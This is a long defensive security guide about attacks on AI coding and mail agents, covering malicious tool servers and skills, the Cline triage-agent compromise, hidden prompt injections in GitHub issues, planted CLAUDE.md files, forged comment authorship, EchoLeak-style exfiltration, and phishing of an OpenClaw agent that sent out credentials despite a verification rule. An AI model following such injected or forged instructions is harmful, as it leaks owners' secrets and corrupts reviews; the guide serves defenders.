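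The server offered three harmless-looking tools. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) reports that each contained hidden instructions to read the developer's SSH keys, Amazon credentials, npm settings and `.env` files, and to collect their contents in a folder for later theft.

The worm could already read those files without the agent. One likely reason it also targeted the agent is that the entry in the agent's settings, like a line planted in its instruction file, would remain after the package was removed and could expose Ines's replacement keys. Security software may also check less closely when a familiar agent opens a credential file than when an unknown program does. These accounts describe what the worm's code was built to do, but give no evidence that an agent followed the worm's instructions.

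The worm also installed a malicious Git hook, a script that Git runs at certain points in a developer's work, so that the malware could return after a cleanup. Socket, the company that found the worm, advises checking both the list of tool servers and the templates Git uses to create hooks in new repositories, according to Help Net Security. Both are stored outside the affected project, so searching only that project would miss them.

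### Skills and their marketplaces

A skill can contain scripts, but most are only text. In May 2026, Koc, Erichsen and colleagues collected 67,453 skills for *ClawHub Security Signals* from ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw. About 10% included code files, and a scanner that looks for malicious programs has little to examine in the rest.

#### Snyk's 13.4%

The Snyk study of 3,984 skills mentioned earlier is the best-known attempt to measure the danger. In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues confirmed 76 malicious payloads and found at least one "critical" issue in about 530 of the skills (13.4%). At least eight malicious skills were still on ClawHub at publication, according to the study's *Technical Report* (2026).

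Snyk (2026) announced that a skill installed in the past month had a 13% chance of containing a critical flaw, which would be true only if people chose skills at random. A "critical" flaw also isn't necessarily malicious. In another post dated the same day, Snyk (2026) described 283 skills with critical flaws that expose credentials and said these were working, popular skills, not active malware, so the label appears to cover careless design as well as theft. Careless skills still matter, because an agent that handles a key in plain text can leave a copy in its transcript. But the 76 confirmed payloads are more relevant to a developer deciding whether strangers are attacking her through skills.

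The percentage also depends on the scanner. Snyk used its own product for the credential study, and because it sells security scanning, it has an interest in a large number, though this doesn't make the number wrong. Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on ClawHub's skills: VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of many antivirus programs; a search for risky patterns in code and text; and SkillSpector, an NVIDIA tool that assesses what a skill instructs an agent to do. All three flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one.

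Much of the disagreement arises because the scanners look for different things. ClawHub's final review classed 206 skills as malicious, of which VirusTotal had flagged 73% and SkillSpector 7%. The review classed another 25,504 as suspicious, and SkillSpector had flagged 75% of those. The malicious skills make up 0.3% of the marketplace and the suspicious ones 38%, so estimates of how much of it is dangerous depend on which label is used. An AI model made nearly all of these final classifications, so they aren't a reliable count of malicious skills.

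A scan can therefore give Ines a reason to reject a skill, but a clean result is only weak evidence that the skill is safe. She can usually read a skill made of text in a few minutes. She should look for commands, downloads and requests for credentials that the skill's purpose doesn't explain, and read any scripts that come with it.

#### Copies of real projects

A developer looking for a skill or tool server on GitHub may also find a copy of the right project with malware attached. In *How I found 10,000 GitHub repositories distributing Trojan malware*, Orchid (2026) describes discovering this method after searching Bing for one of their own projects and finding somebody else's copy of it. The copy had the same name, description and history, and listed Orchid as a contributor. The only addition was a link in the introductory text to a zip archive.

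The attackers deleted and re-created that last commit every few hours, which made the repository look recently updated. Orchid wrote a script that found 10,000 repositories with the same pattern. GitHub took about six weeks to remove the first two that Orchid reported.

A long history and a familiar contributor are poor evidence that a repository is genuine, because anyone can copy both. Ines should follow the link from the maker's website or documentation, and never install from an archive linked in the repository's introductory text. She should also give her agent the exact address, because it may choose the copy if she asks it to find and install a tool server by name.

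### Reviewing a folder before trusting it

Ines can review most small projects in a few minutes, provided she does it before opening the folder in an editor or starting an agent there.

1. She clones the repository from a terminal and lists all the files, including hidden ones, whose names begin with a dot. This shows her large files that GitHub's search skips.
2. She reads the settings in `.claude`, `.gemini`, `.cursor` and `.vscode`, and the tool servers listed in `.mcp.json`. She is looking for commands that run at start-up, a changed address for the AI provider, and anything that grants approval in advance.
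3. She reads the instructions meant for agents, such as `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` and Cursor's rules. A rule about code style is normal, but a rule that tells the agent to run a script needs an explanation.
4. She checks the commands in `package.json`, or the equivalent file in another language, and opens each script they start. If a script is several megabytes long or runs something it has just downloaded, she stops.
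5. She opens the folder in VS Code's Restricted Mode, which is enough for reading code, and grants trust only if she needs to run something.

She should read the files herself in a plain text viewer, rather than leave it to an AI model. Fogel reports that the worm's files began with comments aimed at AI scanners. In one version, the comments were written to make the model declare the file clean. Another version contained text likely to make a cautious model refuse to analyse it. A model's warning is still useful, but she shouldn't assume a file is safe just because a model approved it.

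This review works best against malicious start-up settings, because they can be in only a few places and their commands are in plain text. It is less dependable against malware hidden in ordinary code, as in PolinRider's test files. Ines should also run any project from a stranger, especially one that came with a job offer, in a container or virtual machine that has none of her credentials.

### Fixing versions and checking updates

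A review covers only the version Ines read. If her settings start a tool server with a command that downloads the newest release each time, a thief who publishes a malicious release reaches her at the next session. She can put an exact version number in the command and apply her waiting period when she changes it. For a skill, she can keep a copy of the commit she reviewed and load that copy instead of the author's latest version.

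She can't do this for a tool server that runs on somebody else's machine, because its operator can change the tools or their descriptions at any time. It is safest to use such servers only from companies she already trusts with the data, and to give them tokens with narrow permissions.

Ines also needs to check updates to her employer's repository, since she trusted that folder long ago. She can have Git download new commits without applying them, look at the changes to the settings and instruction files, and then merge. A team can make this easier by requiring a second person to review any change to those files, although an attacker with an administrator's token might be able to remove the rule. Switching to another branch can also bring in new settings, and SafeDep found that Miasma often hid on side branches.

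After updating an extension, skill or tool server, a developer should compare what it can do with what it could do before. If the update adds a start-up command or a tool, she should ask the maker about it. She should also check her personal agent settings occasionally, because SANDWORM_MODE added its tool server there, and reviewing a project would not have revealed it.

In the Nx contributor's case, a waiting period was in the settings but had no effect. Ines can test hers by trying to install a harmless package released that day and confirming that the package manager refuses.

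### Why frequent approval prompts protect less than they seem to

Some of the attacks above can run without the developer's approval, even when the agent requests permission for every command. Claude Code runs its start-up hooks outside the normal approval process, and an editor extension doesn't need the agent's permission for anything.

When a prompt does appear, it may not contain the information Ines needs. In the 0DIN demonstration, the agent ran an ordinary-looking command to initialise a tool. The command started a script that contained the dangerous line, and the final instruction was on a server elsewhere. If a prompt had shown Ines the command, she could have read it in full and approved it without seeing either the line or the instruction.

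Repetition makes this worse. Suppose Ines sees 40 prompts a day over 200 working days, and one of the 8,000 is malicious. She learns from the other 7,999 that clicking "yes" is correct and that stopping to investigate wastes time. SafeDep compares how developers grant trust to how people dismiss cookie banners, though this is an observation rather than a measurement. Koc and colleagues cite related research in which engineers routinely ignored or suppressed warnings from code-checking tools.

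Developers also respond to frequent prompts by permanently approving whole categories of commands. Even permission to run the project's tests can be dangerous. Miasma replaced the test command with its own, so a saved approval would have covered the stealer.

Ines would do better if the agent prompted her only before actions that are rare and hard to undo: installing a package, adding a tool server, changing the agent's settings, pushing code, or connecting to an address it hasn't used before. A sandbox can let routine commands run without a prompt and without access to her credentials. If a prompt appears only twice a day, she has time to open the script it mentions.

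## Letting agents read issues and pull requests

Many projects now run an agent on GitHub's servers that sorts new issues (bug reports and requests) or reviews pull requests as they arrive, often with nobody watching to answer an approval prompt. Ines is thinking of adding one to her library because labelling issues takes her an hour a week.

Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue or pull request on a public repository, or comment on one. The agent has to read that text to do its work, and the build job it runs in gives it a GitHub token, an AI provider key and sometimes a shell. If the agent can also post public comments, it can put a credential where the attacker will read it, which meets the last of Willison's three conditions for theft.

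*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GitHub search in September 2026 returned about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's action for running Claude Code, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's Codex action and 1,600 that refer to Google's action for Gemini. The search doesn't show how many of these workflows a stranger can start.

### The Cline incident

Cline is a coding agent that developers install as an editor extension or a command-line program. On December 21, 2025, its makers added a build job in which Claude sorted new issues. Any GitHub user could start the job by opening an issue. The issue's title went directly into Claude's prompt, and Claude could run shell commands. The company's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) compares this to giving every GitHub user a shell.

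The triage job's GitHub token could read the code and edit issues but couldn't push changes, and the job's only other secret was the AI provider key. The danger was that the job could also write to the package cache used by Cline's nightly release job, though sorting issues didn't require this access. The later attack on TanStack also exploited a package cache.

The release job held tokens for publishing Cline to npm and two extension marketplaces. Cline's developers used them for nightly test versions, but the tokens also worked for ordinary releases.

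Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found the flaw and describes it in *Clinejection*. He tested the first step several times on a copy of the repository, and Claude always ran the command he had planted in an issue title. He reported the problem on January 1, 2026, and followed up several times, but got no real answer. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the triage job within 30 minutes.

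Somebody else had probably used the flaw by then. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reports, from public records of GitHub activity, that an account named glthub-actions opened an issue containing an injection on January 28. The account's name is one letter away from that of GitHub's build service. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed its title to "user error". Khan had also noticed odd failures in the nightly release job between January 31 and February 3, which are consistent with a poisoned cache. He wrote that it was unclear how the intruder got in, but that the triage agent was the most obvious path. Bargury's finding makes that path more likely, but nobody has published a complete trace from the issue to the stolen token.

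Cline then tried to replace its publishing tokens, but deleted the wrong npm token. On February 10 an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold working credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything. Cline had checked an npm page that listed no active tokens for the organisation, but that page didn't include the exposed one. On February 17 someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program.

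The thief used Cline's stolen publishing token to publish a release, but that release didn't steal credentials from Cline's users. It matched the previous version except for a script that installed the open-source agent OpenClaw. OpenClaw isn't malware, but it can run commands and open files, so anyone who found a way to send it prompts could have controlled the machine. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) raises this possibility but reports no sign that anyone did so.

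The altered release was available for about eight hours, and StepSecurity's monitoring flagged it 14 minutes after publication, so anyone who waited a day before installing new releases would have avoided it. StepSecurity estimates that it was downloaded about 4,000 times. The number of machines may be lower, because one machine can download a release more than once.

Cline had successfully replaced its two marketplace tokens on February 9, and its audit found no unauthorised extension releases. With a working marketplace token, the thief could have done much more damage by releasing malicious code in an extension with more than five million installations, many of which update automatically.

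Cline removed its AI triage jobs. It also stopped using the cache in jobs that hold publishing credentials and moved npm releases to trusted publishing.

### How often attackers try this on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo, of the security company Radware, searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for similar attempts (*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, 2026). They collected every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, about 95 million. To include comments and earlier months, they added roughly 48 million items from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity.

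The researchers first searched a month of data for suspicious phrases, but 116 of the 123 matches were false alarms, many of them from people discussing or testing prompt injection. They then looked for hidden text. GitHub never displays HTML comments, which are notes between markers that tell a browser to skip them, but most agents receive an issue's raw text, including the comments.

About 4.9 million items contained hidden text, and two AI models in turn narrowed these to 13,141. In 7,890 of them, GitHub had copied the text from the project's own template for new issues or pull requests. The researchers reviewed the other 5,251 by hand and kept 2,281 findings, about 16 per million items in the full dataset. Relying on the models alone would have greatly exaggerated the danger, because only 32 of the 1,019 items labelled as attacks before the review were attacks. The reviewers found 11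 more attacks among items with other labels.

| Purpose of the hidden text | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | An agent claims a task so that others leave it alone |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | A team asks its AI reviewer to write in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | A template tells agents not to fill in a section meant for a person |
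| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | An outsider asks a triage agent for its token |

The 43 attacks amount to one per 3.3 million items. Nineteen (44%) were aimed at secrets, such as tokens or environment variables. Sixteen were meant to make the agent do something else for the attacker, and eight were meant to change its verdict.

In July 2026, for example, someone filed an ordinary-looking bug report in the Gemini CLI repository and hid a comment in it for the project's agent that spots duplicate issues. The comment named the agent's shell tool and included instructions to save an encoded copy of the agent's GitHub token under a name that looked like normal output. Any later step that printed the value would have leaked the token. In another project, a user of a small game bot requested a new command and hid instructions for the coding agent to make the command award that user a million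 points whenever anyone ran it, and to keep this secret during review.

Twenty-four of the attacks (56%) addressed a specific agent that the project ran, usually for triage. Nine attacks named tools or output fields that appear only in the project's workflow files, so the attackers had evidently read those files. One account lowered these shares by posting the same bait issue in 11 of its own repositories to get agents to star and follow it. Of the other 32 attacks, 19 sought secrets and 24 addressed a specific agent.

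Security researchers may have carried out some of the 43 attacks. Six sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack ran, and several targeted projects that pay for reports of flaws. Nakibly and Babo counted these as attacks because the services can receive real secrets. They excluded 11 harmless probes that were plainly tests.

#### What is growing

New public issues and pull requests rose 55%, from 18.9 million in June 2026 to 29.4 million in September. Over the same period, the rate of hidden text aimed at agents more than doubled, from 7.0 to 15.4 findings per million. Most of that growth came from projects coordinating their own agents. There were 15 attacks in June, including the 11 bait issues, then 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September. These numbers are too small to show a trend.

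Most of the attacks also stayed online. When Nakibly and Babo checked on November 10, 34 of the 43 still had their hidden text, and only one targeted project had removed an attack. Closing an issue doesn't delete its text, so an agent that searches old issues for duplicates could read the attack months later. If Ines finds an attack, she should delete the issue or edit out the hidden text.

#### What the count leaves out

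The census covers only hidden text, so its number of attacks is a minimum. It would have excluded an injection in a visible issue title, like the one Khan used in his Cline tests. Coverage before June is also thin, because GH Archive no longer records most GitHub activity. The researchers also couldn't recover attacks that the two models had wrongly discarded.

A given project's chance of being attacked is also not one in 3.3 million, because 19 of the 43 targeted repositories belonged to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Ines's small library is a less likely target, although an attacker could try the same text on thousands of small projects with almost no effort.

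An attempt isn't a theft either. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks offline, four of five current models never carried one out.

### How the open web compares

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of a public collection of pages from October 2025. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, checked the matches, by hand where necessary, and confirmed 12,075 injections at 285 sites. Searches of two services that catalogue internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387.

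Nakibly and Babo compare their 16 findings per million items with a web rate of about 13 per million pages. The web rate divides the injections from all three sources by the pages from only one. The public collection alone gives a web rate of about 10 per million. The methods also differ too much for a close comparison, because a keyword search misses injections with unusual wording and a search for hidden text misses visible ones.

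The difference in purpose is more informative. Site operators had placed about 80% of the injections in the public collection, and many were intended to disrupt or deter programs that copy web pages. The most common injection was a request for random numbers. Only 13 of the 15,387 were attempts to obtain data, mostly the AI system's own instructions. On GitHub, 19 of the 2,281 findings were attempts to obtain secrets, roughly ten times the share of data-seeking injections in the public collection. This makes sense because an agent in a build job usually has credentials that an attacker could steal, while a program that summarises web pages may not.

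Khodayari and colleagues also tested how 13 models responded to injections when summarising pages. Smaller models reading plain text complied most often, at most 8% of the time. Compliance fell to about 1% or less when the text kept the page's structure.

According to Nakibly and Babo, Google's threat intelligence team found a similar mix of purposes on the web in April 2026. It also found that malicious attempts had increased since late 2025.

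### What researchers have demonstrated

*PromptPwnd*, published by the security company Aikido on December 4, 2025, showed that attackers could use text in issues and pull requests to take over AI agents in GitHub build jobs. Khan points out that it described the same configuration error that Cline made 17 days later when it set up its triage agent.

In April 2026, the researcher Aonan Guan showed in *Comment and Control* that attackers could use pull request titles and issue comments to steal credentials from Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot agents.

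A malicious issue can also manipulate an agent that runs outside GitHub's servers. In May 2025, Invariant Labs demonstrated this through GitHub's tool server, which lets a developer's own agent read issues. A malicious issue in a public repository led the agent to reveal the contents of private repositories. Ines could face the same attack if her laptop agent read her library's issues, because the GitHub token on her laptop also gives access to her employer's private code. A separate token that can read only the library would prevent that leak.

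#### GitInject

Isbarov and colleagues ran 11 attacks in real GitHub build jobs, using temporary repositories they owned. The jobs ran agents built on Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline, and every provider's setup was vulnerable to at least one serious attack. Of 14 attack variants that worked on GitHub, one popular simulated test missed 10 and two others missed all 14. The simulations lacked details such as where a build job stores its token.

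The same instruction was far more effective in a configuration file than in a pull request's description. When an agent reviews a pull request, the job may download the proposed version of the project, including a `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md` file that a stranger added, and the agent then treats that file as the project owner's rules. Six of the nine models tested resisted every attempt to steal data or change a verdict through an issue or pull request description, but seven followed at least one malicious configuration file.

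An attacker could do harm without stealing a credential. In one test, a pull request added a security module with a flaw in how it compared tokens, along with a `CLAUDE.md` file with instructions for the reviewer to leave such comparisons to another team. Claude approved of the comparison, but it reported the flaw when the file was absent.

Isbarov and colleagues then measured how well several defences worked against nine of the attacks, and whether the agents could still complete five ordinary reviews:

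| Defence | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Ordinary reviews completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Don't leave the GitHub token on the build server's disk | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files before the review | 3 | 4 |
| All of the above | 2 | 4 |
| All of the above, and review only trusted authors' changes | 0 | 3 |

The first defence in the table is to set `persist-credentials: false` in GitHub's standard step for downloading code, which normally saves the job's token to disk. This takes one line, and the table lists no drawback. It doesn't protect an AI provider key, which one attack recovered from memory.

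Limiting reviews to trusted authors stopped every attack because every attack in the test came from an outsider. But outsiders then get no automated review, which may defeat the purpose of the agent. Removing the agent's permission to merge code prevented automatic merges, but the attacks still corrupted its reviews.

The counts come from only five runs of each attack, so an attack that never worked could still have a substantial chance of success. Isbarov and colleagues also gave the Gemini job access to the project's secrets by switching it to `pull_request_target`, the trigger that TanStack had used. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, resisted both of the malicious configuration files they received, while Gemini 3.1 Pro followed both.

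### When an attacker forges the author

Ines might tell her agent to apply a fix from an issue only if a maintainer suggested it. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) shows how an attacker can get around that rule without giving the model an instruction.

When an agent fetches an issue, it receives a list of comments, each with the author's name, role and text. GitHub supplies the name and role, but the author controls the text. An attacker can therefore write a comment that appears to end partway through and be followed by another from a maintainer. An ordinary program would still parse this as one comment, but a language model interprets the format less strictly and may treat it as two, even if the punctuation is slightly wrong. If that happens, an agent told to follow maintainers' instructions runs the attacker's command.

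Choi and colleagues demonstrated this against Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. They also forged a record of an earlier step in which the agent had examined a pull request's code and found it harmless. The agent then proposed merging code it had never read. All three agents asked for approval first, but their requests cited the forged facts, so a developer would probably have agreed.

Choi and colleagues also ran simulated tests with GPT-5.2 on tasks such as email, banking and travel planning. Ordinary injected instructions worked in 0.2% of cases, while forged data worked in 49.1%. A filter trained to catch prompt injection detected none of the 108 forgeries. A strict system that tracked where each piece of data came from stopped them all, but the agent then completed 36.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 86.5%.

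These were late-2025 models, and newer ones may do better. But an agent that resists injected instructions may still believe false information. A program outside the model should check who wrote each comment, using the name and role that GitHub supplies separately from the comment's text. When Ines's agent tells her that a maintainer recommended a command, she should open the issue on GitHub and see who wrote the recommendation.

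### Setting up a triage agent

Ines can arrange her triage agent so that a successful injection achieves little more than a wrong label.

1. She decides who can start it. If the agent runs only after she approves an issue, a stranger can't start it at will. She should look at the issue's raw text before approving, because once the agent runs, a hidden instruction can affect it as before.
2. She gives it no shell, and no tools for editing files or opening web pages. It only needs to read the issue and choose from a fixed list of labels.
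3. She limits its GitHub token to reading issues and adding labels. The token shouldn't be able to push code, change workflows or merge pull requests.
4. She keeps cloud keys, publishing tokens and other repository secrets out of any job that a stranger's text can start. The job still needs some way to pay for the model, so she creates a separate AI provider key with a low spending limit. Isbarov and colleagues estimate that one very long pull request could cost its victim $1.11 in model charges, and an attacker can send many.
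5. She keeps the release job separate, including its cache.
6. She has a program remove outsiders' hidden text before the agent reads the issue. The program identifies outsiders from GitHub's own author information.
7. She treats the agent's verdict as a suggestion. A label such as "safe" must not by itself start a job that holds credentials, approve a change or skip a check.

One attack in the census shows why the last rule matters. A hidden note in an issue for Microsoft's Agent Framework claimed that somebody had already reviewed the issue, and it instructed the triage agent to report a pass. If a program moves to the next step whenever the agent reports a pass, an attacker only has to get the agent to output that one word. Ines can let the agent recommend approval, but make the program wait for an approval that only she can give.

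As a further precaution, an agent that reviews pull requests should load its instruction files from the main branch, never from the change under review. Removing Markdown files catches `CLAUDE.md` and similar files, but some agents also load instructions or tools from other file types. Agent makers keep adding new types, so Ines would have to check the list after each major update.

If a library gets only a few issues a day, its maintainer could also do without the automatic agent. She could copy a batch of issues into a chat with no tools or credentials and ask for suggested labels. An injection could still distort the suggestions, but the only data it could expose would be the issues, which are already public.

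### The cost of removing hidden text

Removing every HTML comment would be simpler than sorting comments by author. GitHub already removes them for its Copilot cloud agent, and none of the attacks in Nakibly and Babo's replay worked once the comments were gone. But for many projects, removing them all would delete far more useful text than malicious text, since only about one finding in 53 was an attack.

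Some projects use hidden comments to keep several agents from working on the same task. An agent posts a comment claiming an issue, waits a few seconds, and rereads the thread to see whether another agent claimed it first. If a filter removed hidden comments, two agents could start the same work. Teams would also lose the notes they use to set their AI reviewer's language or mark which parts of a form agents should leave for a person.

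Filtering by author avoids most of this. Owners, members and other insiders wrote 94% of the comments that coordinated a project's own agents. Of the 30 attacks that didn't come from a repository owner's account, 29 came from accounts with no connection to the project, and the account behind the other no longer exists on GitHub. Filtering by author alone can still remove useful text, because GitHub copies a project's template into issues and pull requests that outsiders open. The program should keep hidden text that exactly matches the template.

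Projects that rely on hidden markers also need to check who wrote each one before acting on it. In 10 projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers that recorded an approval, readiness to merge or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment can type the same text. The researchers saw no attacker copy a marker that a project used, and they didn't test whether the projects' programs check the author. A label or status that only maintainers can set is safer for granting permission, because an outsider can't create it by commenting.

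## Connecting an agent to a mailbox

Ines would like an agent to summarise her mail each morning and help her answer people who use her library. Her mailbox, like the library's issue tracker, accepts text from strangers. The issues are public, so her triage agent reveals little if it repeats them. The other messages in her mailbox are private, and some could be used to get into her accounts.

### What a thief could find in the mail

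When Ines listed her credentials, she searched her laptop and account settings but not her mailbox. A search there for words such as "key" and "password" turns up invitations to company projects, dozens of expired sign-in codes, and a test server key that a colleague emailed her two years ago and that may still work.

An attacker who knows Ines's address can have a password reset link sent to her at any time by entering the address on a website's "forgot password" page. Fowler warns in *Agentic Email* that the attacker could then get the link from an agent that reads her mail. He repeats Willison's example of a friendly message that tells an assistant its owner wants his reset emails forwarded to a new address and deleted from his inbox. An agent that can read and send mail meets all three of Willison's conditions for theft without any other tool.

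### Mail tools that steal

Web applications use Postmark to send receipts, password resets and similar messages. In September 2025, a developer using the name phanpak published an npm package called postmark-mcp, a tool server that let an agent send mail through Postmark. Postmark was not involved and had not published its own tool server on npm. The security company Koi, which discovered that the package was stealing email, found that the developer had taken the code from Postmark's genuine GitHub repository. In version 1.0.16, the developer added one line that sent a blind copy of every message to an address the developer controlled.

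The agents using the package did nothing wrong. They called a tool to send a message, the message arrived, and the tool reported success. The package copied only outgoing mail, so it would not have exposed old messages in Ines's inbox. But if her employer's web service had used it, the package's author would have received the reset links that the service sent to customers.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) reports that the author uploaded the package on September 15 and released the malicious version on September 17. Koi presents the case as a warning about tools that behave well for months before they turn malicious, but these dates don't support that reading. Ines could have avoided the package by noticing that it was two days old, or by looking for a link to it in Postmark's documentation.

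The number of victims is also uncertain. Koi assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and guessed from this that 300 organisations were sending the package's author between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. The email company Paubox reports a total of 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm, some of which would have been of the harmless versions. The author deleted the package after Koi asked for an explanation, but copies already installed kept working.

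There seems to be no confirmed case from 2026 of an agent or skill built to read inboxes and steal from them, although many skills request enough access to do so. Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* examined 1,937 skills from the ClawHub marketplace and found that 336 requested access to Google Workspace, Google's mail and document service for organisations, and 170 requested access to Microsoft 365. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 skills, judged 49 likely to be malicious. The closest case to inbox theft was one that collected LinkedIn passwords and two-factor authentication secrets. With access to the victim's mailbox, such a skill could also have read any codes sent by email.

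### Instructions hidden in a message

A legitimate agent can also leak mail. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a way to take an organisation's data through Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee one email. Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using the employee's mail and documents. The researchers called the attack EchoLeak.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an attacker can steal a company's confidential information by emailing an employee who uses Copilot. The employee doesn't have to open the email. When they later ask Copilot about a project, it retrieves the attacker's email along with the company's documents and follows the instructions in the email. Copilot then puts confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's mail or chat program loads the image automatically, which sends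 the details to the attacker.

The attack got past three Microsoft defences. A filter for injected instructions let the email through. A second filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed links written in one particular format. The program would load images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft service that fetched other addresses on request. PromptArmor's later demonstration against Antigravity got past a list of approved sites in much the same way.

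Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" attack of its kind because it worked on a real product. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, a month before Aim Security published it, and knew of no attacks on customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while its score in the US government's vulnerability database was 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

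The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research tool connected to Gmail. An email contained invisible instructions for the tool to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address that included that data. OpenAI's servers made the request, so monitoring on the victim's laptop or office network would not have detected it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

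In January 2026, another demonstration used an emailed instruction to extract a private key from Clawdbot, the agent since renamed OpenClaw. A private key is the secret half of a key pair used to prove identity, as in SSH, so the attacker obtained a credential and not just email. Snyk's *Your Clawdbot (OpenClaw) AI Assistant Has Shell Access* describes a separate attack in which Snyk researcher Luca Beurer-Kellner emailed a Clawdbot agent to extract data through its access to the mailbox.

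#### Six thousand failed attempts

In a later test, Fernando Irarrázaval gave an OpenClaw agent a secret and invited the public to extract it by email. Willison (2026) reports that about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and none succeeded. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had written rules never to reveal credentials, run commands or send data elsewhere because of anything in an email. Willison sees the result as evidence that model makers' training against injection is working, but he still advises against relying on it where an attack could do irreversible damage.

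The agent in the contest was in some ways easier to defend than one connected to Ines's mailbox would be. It didn't reply without its owner's approval, so attackers couldn't learn from its answers and adjust their next message. The hundreds of hostile emails may also have made the model more likely to treat any one of them as an attack. An attacker would need to send Ines only one message, and it would arrive among forty ordinary ones.

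An attack that fails can still leave malicious text in an agent's memory. In a test by the security company IronCore Labs, OpenClaw running on GPT-5.4 refused to forward private emails to an attacker, or left the decision to the user. But it copied parts of the malicious emails into its daily memory files, some of them word for word. The agent reads these files in later sessions, and the text may have no label showing that it came from a stranger.

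### Requests that look ordinary

An attacker may be able to use the same kind of email that fools people, without hiding anything in it. Varonis, which sells data security software, tested this in *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) by building an OpenClaw agent named Pinchy and sending it such emails. Pinchy looked after a Gmail inbox filled with invented but realistic material, including Amazon cloud keys, a customer list, calendar invitations and conversations between colleagues.

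Varonis ran four scenarios with two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, under two sets of instructions. One set was standard productivity instructions, and the other was stricter and written to detect phishing, according to The Next Web's *Researchers tricked an OpenClaw AI agent into leaking AWS keys*.

| What the attacker sent | Standard instructions | Strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| A request from "Dan", the team lead, for access to a test system during an emergency | Sent the credentials | Sent the credentials |
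| A casual request for this week's customer list | Sent the list | Sent the list |
| A gift card offer with a link to a fake site | Opened the site and entered made-up details, then recognised the fraud | Refused |
| A request to connect a fake timesheet app to the Google account | Investigated and refused | Investigated and refused |

"Dan" wrote from an outside Gmail address. Pinchy searched the mailbox and sent back cloud keys, database connection strings, and SSH credentials with details of the internal machines they gave access to. The strict instructions required Pinchy to verify identities before acting on sensitive requests. In its reasoning afterwards, Pinchy acknowledged that it had broken this rule.

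The attacker got the customer list, which covered 247 companies, by claiming to be working on a presentation from home and to have no access to the customer database.

Pinchy did much better against technical tricks. When the fake timesheet app asked for access, Pinchy worked out where the sign-in process would send the user, visited that site and stopped. Varonis gave it only partial credit because visiting an attacker's site is itself risky. The agent also recognised messages impersonating Amazon, Microsoft and Google. An employee might have missed the fake app but wondered why Dan was writing from a private address.

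The test covered only four scenarios and one synthetic mailbox. Varonis reports whether the agent passed each scenario but gives no success rate over repeated runs, so Ines can't tell from the results how often a request like Dan's would work. Varonis also reports that adding a section on email safety to the agent's instructions "measurably reduced" compromises, but it gives no figures and says the section was not a complete defence against credential theft.

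A difference in their rules may help explain why Pinchy failed while Irarrázaval's agent withstood 6,000 attempts, though the models and set-ups also differed. Pinchy had to verify who was asking, which left the model to decide whether an urgent message from a familiar name was good enough. Irarrázaval's agent was forbidden to reveal credentials in response to an email, whoever had sent it. A flat ban gives an attacker less room to persuade the model, and a program outside the model can enforce part of the ban by blocking messages that contain recognisable keys.

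*Anyone can email your agent (MachineMail)* (Neely, 2026) describes MachineMail, a service launched in November 2026 that gives agents their own inboxes and scores each incoming message for hostile intent before the agent reads it. Such a filter may catch crude injections but may not help much against a polite request. Dan's message was suspicious mainly because of the address it came from, which a program can compare with the company's staff list. Since senders can forge an address, the program should also use the mail provider's check that the message really came from there.

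### What a grant allows

Ines connects the agent to her mailbox by clicking "Allow" on a page run by Google or Microsoft, so she doesn't give the agent her password. Google or Microsoft then issues tokens to the product that runs the agent. This system is called OAuth, and the permission she gives is called a grant. The product gets an access token, which usually lasts about an hour with Google, and a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens when it needs them. The tokens work without Ines's password or second factor.

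The page lists what the product may do. Google divides Gmail access into more than a dozen permissions, some of which group actions in misleading ways. For example, the permission to manage drafts also allows sending. Another permission lets an app create mail filters, which an agent that summarises messages doesn't need. Microsoft separates drafting from sending, so its `Mail.ReadWrite.Shared` permission lets an app create, read, change and delete mail, but not send it.

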